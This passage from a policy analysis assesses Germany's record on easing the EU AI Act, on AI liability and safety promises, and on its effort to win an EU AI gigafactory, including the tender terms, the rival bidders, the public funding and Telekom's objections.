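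The Omnibus changes how the AI Act applies to machinery. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to some regulated products, including medical devices and toys, on top of each product's own safety law. For others, including cars and aircraft, the EU has to take the requirements into account when it writes the rules for that sector. The Omnibus moves machinery from the first group to the second, which Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026) describes as an attempt to avoid double regulation. A manufacturer of industrial robots will therefore still have to meet AI requirements, but within one body of law.

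### How much Germany achieved

| German demand | Result | Credit due to Germany |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay for high-risk uses | Met in full, with four extra months | Limited |
| One-year delay for regulated products | Met in full | Limited |
| Fixed dates | Met in full | Shared with several states and the Parliament |
| Industrial AI out of the AI Act | Met in part, for machinery | Substantial, but shared with the Parliament |
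| Relief for smaller companies | Met at least in part | Limited |
| No separate fundamental rights assessment | Not among the main changes | None evident |
| Fewer uses on the high-risk list | Not among the main changes | None evident |

Germany probably helped to make a delay politically acceptable. It publicly asked for one before the Commission made its proposal, and it got France to join the request. But the missing standards were a problem for every member state, and the Commission had its own reasons to act. The length of the delay also suggests that it was not a German victory. In February, when the draft already gave high-risk uses until December 2027, Germany was still asking for only 12 months. Sweden strongly supported the longer period.

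The government can more plausibly claim credit for the change on machinery. The German machinery industry had complained about double regulation, Merz took up its demand in April, and the negotiators granted a version of it within weeks. In PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*, Hartmut Rauen of the machinery makers' association VDMA welcomed Merz's intervention as well timed. But he also praised an initiative in the Parliament with the same aim, so it is hard to say what would have happened without the chancellor. Merz had also asked for more than the negotiators granted, since industrial AI includes software that has nothing to do with the safety of a machine, although much of that software is not high-risk anyway.

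Most of the relief for smaller companies was in the Commission's own plan, which extended existing concessions to somewhat larger firms. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that some categories of business now face easier requirements.

Germany seems to have had less success with the substance of the high-risk rules. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, describes the main changes as new deadlines, clearer responsibilities for supervisors and more legal clarity, with the risk-based approach intact. These changes include neither a shorter high-risk list nor an end to the rights assessment. The German government had said in April that the Parliament's position on the assessment was essentially the same as its own, so it could not have claimed sole credit for any relief.

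The coalition promised an effort to lighten the AI Act and has clearly made one. Bitkom's *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026) welcomed the longer deadlines and the end of duplicate tests and paperwork, but said the deal fell short of what was possible.

### Was it right to ease the rules?

The main argument for a delay is that harmonised standards are missing. A company that follows such a standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. Without one, it has to work out for itself what terms like "appropriate" accuracy mean, and a supervisor may later disagree. The Commission had also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

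Opponents of the delay replied that the EU should have sped up work on the standards instead. The Catholic welfare association Deutscher Caritasverband took this view because its clients are often vulnerable people whom the rules protect. It would have accepted a delay until October 2027 only as a last resort. Austria had a cleverer proposal, which was to start the requirements on time but postpone the fines, so that supervisors could advise companies and order corrections in the meantime. This would have protected people sooner, though companies would still have had to build systems without knowing exactly what the law required. The delay is defensible if the standards arrive well before December 2027, but if they don't, the dispute over delaying the rules will return.

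Without the compromise, machine builders would have to follow two laws for one safety function, which is a real burden. Defenders of the old arrangement can answer that the AI Act already let manufacturers combine the tests and paperwork for both laws. The compromise seems reasonable, as long as the new machinery requirements are as strict as the ones they replace. Taylor Wessing (2026) warned that, until new standards exist, manufacturers must still assess risks according to the current state of technology.

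The argument for relieving small firms is that compliance has fixed costs, since a start-up with ten employees needs much the same documentation as a large group. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* cites the Commission's estimate of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029, but that estimate covers its whole package of digital simplifications. In the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), the labour committee opposed extending the concessions to mid-sized firms on the grounds that a small company's software can do as much damage as a large one's, while the economic committee supported the extension.

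The main argument against the delay concerns people's rights. Euronews (2025) reported that the postponed rules cover software that sorts CVs, marks exams and assesses loan applications, and that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the delay. The Bundesrat's labour committee warned that discriminatory systems could stay in use for longer without full regulation.

The delay may have effects well beyond 2027. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have 16 more months to sell recruitment software that may never have to meet the requirements. Existing systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, and Spain proposed the same deadline for all others.

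Employment discrimination is already illegal and data protection law continues to apply, as supporters of the delay can point out. But a rejected applicant first has to suspect discrimination and find some evidence of it. The AI Act's testing and documentation duties would help provide that evidence, and delaying them is probably the most serious drawback of the Omnibus.

Another complaint is that the delay was unfair to companies that had prepared on time, because they paid for lawyers and tests that their competitors could put off. The final text arrived only days before the old deadline, although Finland had warned in February that firms needed to know the rules well before August. The companies' work is not wasted, since most of the requirements will still come, but firms may be slower to prepare next time.

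The Greens objected more broadly, arguing in *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026) that strong protection of fundamental rights can be a competitive advantage for Europe. In March, Wildberger had told the Bundestag about a founder from Munich whose first customer was in the United States because the legal framework there was faster and simpler (*zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI*, 2026). One start-up is weak evidence, and neither side has shown how much the AI Act itself affects sales.

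### AI liability and AI safety

In the same paragraph of the coalition agreement, the parties promised to examine whether the EU needs to change its liability rules for AI. The Commission has abandoned its proposal on AI liability. The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, that injures people, damages property or destroys data. But it does not compensate someone who loses a job or a loan because an algorithm discriminated against them.

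The EU agreed on that directive in 2024, so implementing it does not fulfil the coalition's promise. Liability does not appear in the government's April 2026 account of its AI demands, so on this evidence the promise is still unfulfilled.

CDU, CSU and SPD also promised to support "AI Safety" in the development of key technologies. The term usually refers to research and precautions against harmful behaviour by AI systems, including the loss of human control over very capable ones. The parties attached no budget, institution or date to the promise. Wildberger told the Bundestag in March that safety was "our moat", a lasting advantage over competitors, but announced no safety research programme.

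Germany's request for new systemic-risk criteria could affect safety more directly. Providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the AI Act identifies these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Broader criteria could cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power, or exempt a large one from the extra duties.

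## The promise to bring an AI gigafactory to Germany

On page 68 of the coalition agreement, CDU, CSU and SPD wrote: "we will bring at least one of the European AI gigafactories to Germany". The government can't deliver this alone. A private consortium has to apply and raise most of the money. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, chooses the winners. The federal government can add money and buy computing time.

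### What counts as a gigafactory

In 2025 a gigafactory meant a data centre with about 100,000 latest-generation AI chips. That was around four times as many as in the Jupiter supercomputer in Jülich, according to heise online's *Billion-euro project for AI gigafactory of German tech companies failed for now*. The coalition agreement's research chapter also uses the figure of 100,000.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) instead sets the minimum size relative to Europe's most powerful AI factories today. A gigafactory needs at least three to four times as many advanced processors as they have, depending on which of two categories, or lots, the consortium bids for. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU information site, lists the threshold and funding for each lot.

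| | Lot 1 (smaller sites) | Lot 2 (larger sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to four | Up to three |
| Chips in phase one | At least as many as the leading EU AI factory | Up to twice as many |
| Chips in phase two | At least three times as many | At least four times as many |
| EU money per site, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
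| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Heise online's comparison with Jupiter implies that the leading AI factory has about 25,000 advanced chips. If that is right, a smaller site would eventually need about 75,000 and a larger one about 100,000. Germany could therefore win a smaller site and keep the promise on page 68, but still fall short of the 100,000 GPUs in the research chapter. A smaller site might open with no more chips than Jupiter has now.

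AI factories are a different programme from gigafactories, despite the similar name. The EU has 19 AI factories, which offer start-ups and small companies access to public supercomputers and free support. Jupiter is one of these supercomputers, so Germany already has an AI factory, but it cannot count this towards the promise. Private companies lead the gigafactories, which are industrial facilities that sell most of their services.

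Purely private data centres don't count either. The best-known German example is Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich's Tucherpark, which opened in February 2026 after an investment of around €1 billion. In November the company announced that it would double the number of chips and raise the site's power to 20 megawatts, for just under €250 million more. In *Ausverkauft*, Bernhard names Siemens and Daimler Truck among the customers and reports that developers are training the German language model Soofi there. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, praised the site as an investment without state money. The coalition can't claim it as its gigafactory, because the EU neither selected the site nor buys computing time on it.

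The government itself blurred the distinction in June 2025 by announcing that Telekom and the American chip maker Nvidia would take part in a gigafactory. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had initially promised only 10,000 chips for the project, which was to run alongside the EU programme.

A much larger private project could cause the same confusion. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, wants to spend about €5.6 billion by 2033 on a data centre in Dummerstorf in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. *Deutschland bekommt ein neues KI-Rechenzentrum für 5,6 Milliarden Euro* (Hesse, 2026) puts its planned capacity at 240 megawatts, twelve times that of the enlarged Munich site. The data centre would count towards the promise only as part of a winning bid.

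### From one German bid to several

The coalition lost its best chance of a strong German bid six weeks after the government took office. Deutsche Telekom, the cloud provider Ionos, SAP, Siemens and the Schwarz Group had wanted to plan a data centre together, but they had not agreed on a proposal by the EU's June 2025 deadline for expressions of interest. According to heise online, Telekom and Schwarz both wanted to lead, and their corporate cultures didn't fit together. The companies also disagreed about the site. Schwarz pointed to its data centre project in Lübbenau, Brandenburg, while the premiers of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia put forward their own states.

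Telekom, Schwarz and Ionos then stopped working together. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest from across the EU, reportedly six of them for German sites. The Bavarian state government backed one called Blue Swan. In an answer published by the Bavarian state parliament, the state's science ministry described this as a first step and said the exact make-up of the consortia would become clearer afterwards.

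The federal government did not try to bring the rivals back together. In August 2025 it told the Bundestag that it had not steered the companies' decisions and that doing so would be inappropriate ("nicht sachgerecht"). The Bundesregierung's *Zum möglichen Aufbau einer KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland* (2025) gives as the reason that a gigafactory is essentially a commercial service for which the EU is seeking operators and investors. The government also left the choice of site to the operators. It had offered talks to every company that approached it and kept their names confidential.

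This restraint fits oddly with the promise "we will bring". It is easier to defend legally, because Germany will be one of the buyers in the tender, and assembling one of the bids would invite complaints from other bidders. Competition may also produce a better plan than a political compromise would. But Germany has only a few companies that can build and run a data centre of this size, and rival bids divide their money, staff and customers.

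Telekom and Schwarz later discussed a joint gigafactory, according to reports mentioned in *Pläne für eine europäische KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland* (Lemke, Bremer and colleagues, 2026), a set of 39 questions to the government from the Left party. But the two were competing again when the tender opened in July. *Digitale Souveränität*, a report by the news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, adds that SAP and Siemens had held back from the start, which had helped end the idea of a single national bid.

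The government concentrated on demand instead. On 14 January 2026 it invited federal and state officials and industry representatives to a six-hour workshop at the digital ministry. According to the newspaper Handelsblatt, which Lemke and colleagues quote, the aim was to commit internally to directing the computing needs of the federation and the Länder to a German gigafactory. Officials had already asked the Länder how many chips they needed. Seeking this commitment was probably the most useful thing the government could do without choosing a bidder, because a data centre with reliable customers is much easier to finance. The workshop matters less if the participants only exchanged estimates.

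### The tender and the bidders

In August 2025 the government expected the EU to choose the sites by the end of June 2026, but the tender didn't open until 30 July. When it opened, *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026) reported that the federal government was pressing for a German site.

Under the tender, the EU and 18 member states, including Germany, will jointly buy computing time from up to seven gigafactories. As anchor customers, they are meant to persuade private investors to pay for the rest. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the selection is due in early 2027 and operations are expected to begin within 18 months. A gigafactory can occupy one site or several, including sites in different countries.

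EuroHPC JU also expects the facilities to be in at least seven member states. Since at most seven gigafactories are on offer, Germany will probably get only one, unless it shares others with its neighbours. The German consortia are therefore competing mainly with each other, and each additional German bid improves the country's chances less than it might seem.

The original deadline for both lots was 12 November. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for smaller sites to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. The deadline for larger sites, which had already been moved to 3 December, did not change. For technical reasons, all bidders had to submit their documents again through new links, even if they had already finished.

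By early December, no German consortium was publicly known to have submitted a bid for either lot. Several had announced or reportedly planned one.

| Contender | Site or partners | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | Prefers Bavaria | No investment decision in November 2026 |
| Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's IT arm | Suggested Lübbenau in 2025 | Competing separately in July 2026 |
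| Hochtief, a construction group from Essen | Lost Vodafone and Ionos as partners | Bid still planned on 3 December 2026 |
| Polarise, a cloud provider from Düsseldorf | Part of a consortium | Announced its intention in August 2026 |
| Blue Swan | Bavaria | Among the contenders in July 2026 |
| Impossible Cloud, from Hamburg | Not known | Among the contenders in July 2026 |

Unusually, Polarise (2026) announced its plan in its own press release. Most of what is known about Hochtief comes from Handelsblatt. In October, Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* relayed the newspaper's report that Hochtief was preparing its own application. Six weeks later, Vodafone and Ionos left Hochtief's consortium, according to Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026), which also cites Handelsblatt. The news came on 3 December, the day bidding closed for the larger sites.

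Losing a telecoms group and a cloud provider is a serious problem for Hochtief, a builder that can put up a data centre but needs partners to run the software, connect the customers and sell the computing time. If Hochtief did not bid by 3 December, it has until February to find replacements and apply for a smaller site. Telekom can also apply by then.

### What Germany would pay

Under the 2025 plan, Germany would pay an estimated minimum of €0.5 billion to €0.83 billion towards a gigafactory. The Commission put the total cost at €3 billion to €5 billion, and the government expected the consortium to bear about two thirds, which leaves €1 billion to €1.67 billion of public money. Member states have to contribute at least as much as the EU, so Germany would pay at least half of that.

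The government planned to contribute €805 million from the special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality, which is near the top of that range. But companies already assumed in 2025 that a gigafactory would cost at least €6 billion. At that price, Germany would have to contribute €1 billion under the same formula.

In August 2026 the research ministry reported that the government had raised the sum by about €200 million to €1 billion (*Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf*, 2026). Under the new tender, the EU offers up to €1 billion for a larger site and up to €500 million for a smaller one, and member states match what it pays. Germany could therefore match the maximum EU contribution for one larger site or two smaller ones. The increase suggests that the government was hoping for a larger site, but the deadline for larger sites has now passed.

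The 2026 model also changes what the public money buys. An EU regulation adopted at the start of the year allowed the EU and the member states to support gigafactories either by contributing directly or by buying computing time. In the tender, they chose to buy computing time. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital policy group Open Future, describes this as public money in the form of guaranteed demand.

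This benefits taxpayers because the state receives something it can use, such as computing time for universities and public authorities, and carries less of the risk if construction goes wrong. It is harder for the consortium, because a construction grant helps pay for the building and the chips, whereas income from computing time arrives only once the machines are running. The investors must therefore raise more of the money in advance, and banks will want to know how firm the public orders are.

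Public support also no longer covers a fixed share of the costs. Open Future cites a newer Commission estimate of at least €4 billion to €5 billion per gigafactory. If a smaller site costs €4 billion, the maximum of €1 billion from the EU and the host country would cover a quarter, compared with a third under the 2025 plan. Public support could cover 40 percent of a larger site costing €5 billion, although a larger site would probably cost more than €5 billion.

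Most of the EU's share isn't secure yet. If all seven gigafactories received the maximum, the EU would pay €1 billion in phase one and €4 billion in phase two. When the tender opened, only about €1 billion had been committed (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). EuroHPC JU expects most of the funds to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. A consortium that plans for 100,000 chips is therefore relying on money that EU governments and the European Parliament still have to approve.

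### Telekom's objections

On 9 November 2026, four days after EuroHPC JU extended the deadline, Telekom's chief executive Tim Höttges said he was somewhat disappointed by the tender. Bernhard reports two complaints from the press conference.

Höttges objected first that there would be too few public orders. He said the public sector was originally meant to account for 30 to 35 percent of utilisation, but that this figure covers only the computing part of the service, so the real level would be 10 to 15 percent at most. He also objected that operators must keep 60 percent of their capacity available for public bodies, which would leave expensive machines idle. He said his investors could not finance a gigafactory on these terms.

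If public bodies paid for 15 percent of the data centre's capacity but the operator had to reserve 60 percent for them, 45 percent would be held back from private customers with no guarantee that anyone would pay for it. The operator might recover some of this income if it were allowed to sell reserved hours at short notice when no public body wants them. But a car maker that plans months of simulations is unlikely to pay full price for capacity it could lose.

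Höttges has an interest in making the terms sound bad, since Telekom would profit from better ones and still had time to bid for a smaller site. But the company's experience in Munich makes his complaint more credible, because a company that can sell its capacity privately has little reason to reserve more than half of it for the state. The first stage there sold out within months, and Ferri Abolhassan, who runs Telekom's IT subsidiary T-Systems, claimed he could easily fill six or seven more floors. He said money, land and even electricity were available, and the hard part was finding enough customers to earn the investment back.

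Munich is weaker evidence of demand for a full gigafactory, because large industrial customers who can fill 10,000 or 20,000 chips may not be able to fill 100,000. Abolhassan himself said that smaller companies need a lot of advice before they can use such a service. Christian Temath of the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS warned in 2025 that a gigafactory would succeed only with suitable services at competitive prices. He proposed starting with fewer than 100,000 chips, because the systems would otherwise be obsolete within a few years. The tender's two phases largely follow this approach, but they don't solve the problem of reserved capacity.

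When EuroHPC JU extended the deadline, it said that the content of the tender documents would stay the same. At the Munich event, Wildberger praised the expansion as a commitment to "Team Ja" (team yes), and economy minister Katherina Reiche called computing power the deciding factor in where industry locates today. Neither minister's remark addresses Höttges's point. The government could help most by following the January workshop with contracts under which federal and state authorities use the capacity that operators must reserve for them. In March, Lemke and colleagues had asked whether the government planned guaranteed purchases, loans or other guarantees on top of its direct contribution.

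Höttges said that Germany absolutely needed one or more gigafactories, but that Telekom did not. The company wants one if it can make money with it. That is reasonable for a listed company, but it is uncomfortable for the government, which has promised to bring a gigafactory to Germany.

### Electricity and American chips

Critics have doubted whether Germany, and especially Bavaria, is a good place for such a large consumer of electricity. In 2025 heise online pointed to Bavaria's high industrial power prices and grid bottlenecks. Höttges nevertheless prefers Bavaria and says neither the site nor the power supply is the limiting factor, even for a data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts.

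An expert report for the economy ministry, which the government cited in an answer to the Bundestag, estimates that German data centres could use about 42 terawatt-hours a year by 2035. A gigafactory that drew 100 megawatts around the clock would use just under 0.9 terawatt-hours a year, about 2 percent of that total. One gigafactory would therefore be manageable nationally, but it could still overload a local grid.

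From January 2027, German data centres must cover all their electricity use with renewable power. Operators only have to match their use with renewable purchases over the accounting period, so a data centre can still run on coal or gas power on a windless night. The Left has asked whether certificates are enough and whether a gigafactory should have to finance new wind and solar plants. Requiring new plants would be stricter, since buying existing green power may leave less of it for others.

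Public opinion could become a bigger obstacle than the grid. Reiche warned in Munich against letting legitimate concerns turn into blanket resistance. She cited the United States, where many municipalities had imposed moratoriums or building conditions on data centres after residents protested about their power and water use.

The EU wants gigafactories to strengthen Europe's sovereignty by reducing its dependence on American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but the chips will still be largely American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to their hardware. The German government admitted in August 2025 that complete independence from suppliers outside the EU was probably not a sensible goal.

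Under the conditions known in 2025, only companies based in the EU could run a gigafactory. A European operator gives customers more control over who handles their data and who can cut off their service, but it does not protect them if the US restricts chip exports or Nvidia raises its prices. These risks recur each time the operator has to replace ageing chips. European suppliers may get a share of the orders. Wildberger announced that the Munich site would use chips from the Dresden start-up Sparxity, which would give the young company a useful first customer, but its chips are not yet an alternative to Nvidia's.

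### When a German gigafactory could open

If a German consortium bid for a larger site and signed a contract in spring 2027, it would have to start operating by autumn 2028. A smaller site would probably open later, because bidding for it closes only in February. A contract signed in summer 2027 would mean opening around the start of 2029, just before the next regular election. Both dates are for phase one, and the full number of chips would come later.

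That is late for the government's other AI plans. The AI roadmap of the Hightech Agenda Deutschland, the government's research and technology strategy, aims for at least three European "frontier AI labs" that develop new classes of models by 2028. These labs would need large amounts of computing power well before they produced results. Even if everything goes to plan, they would have to do much of their early work on Jupiter, in private data centres such as the one in Munich, or on rented American machines.
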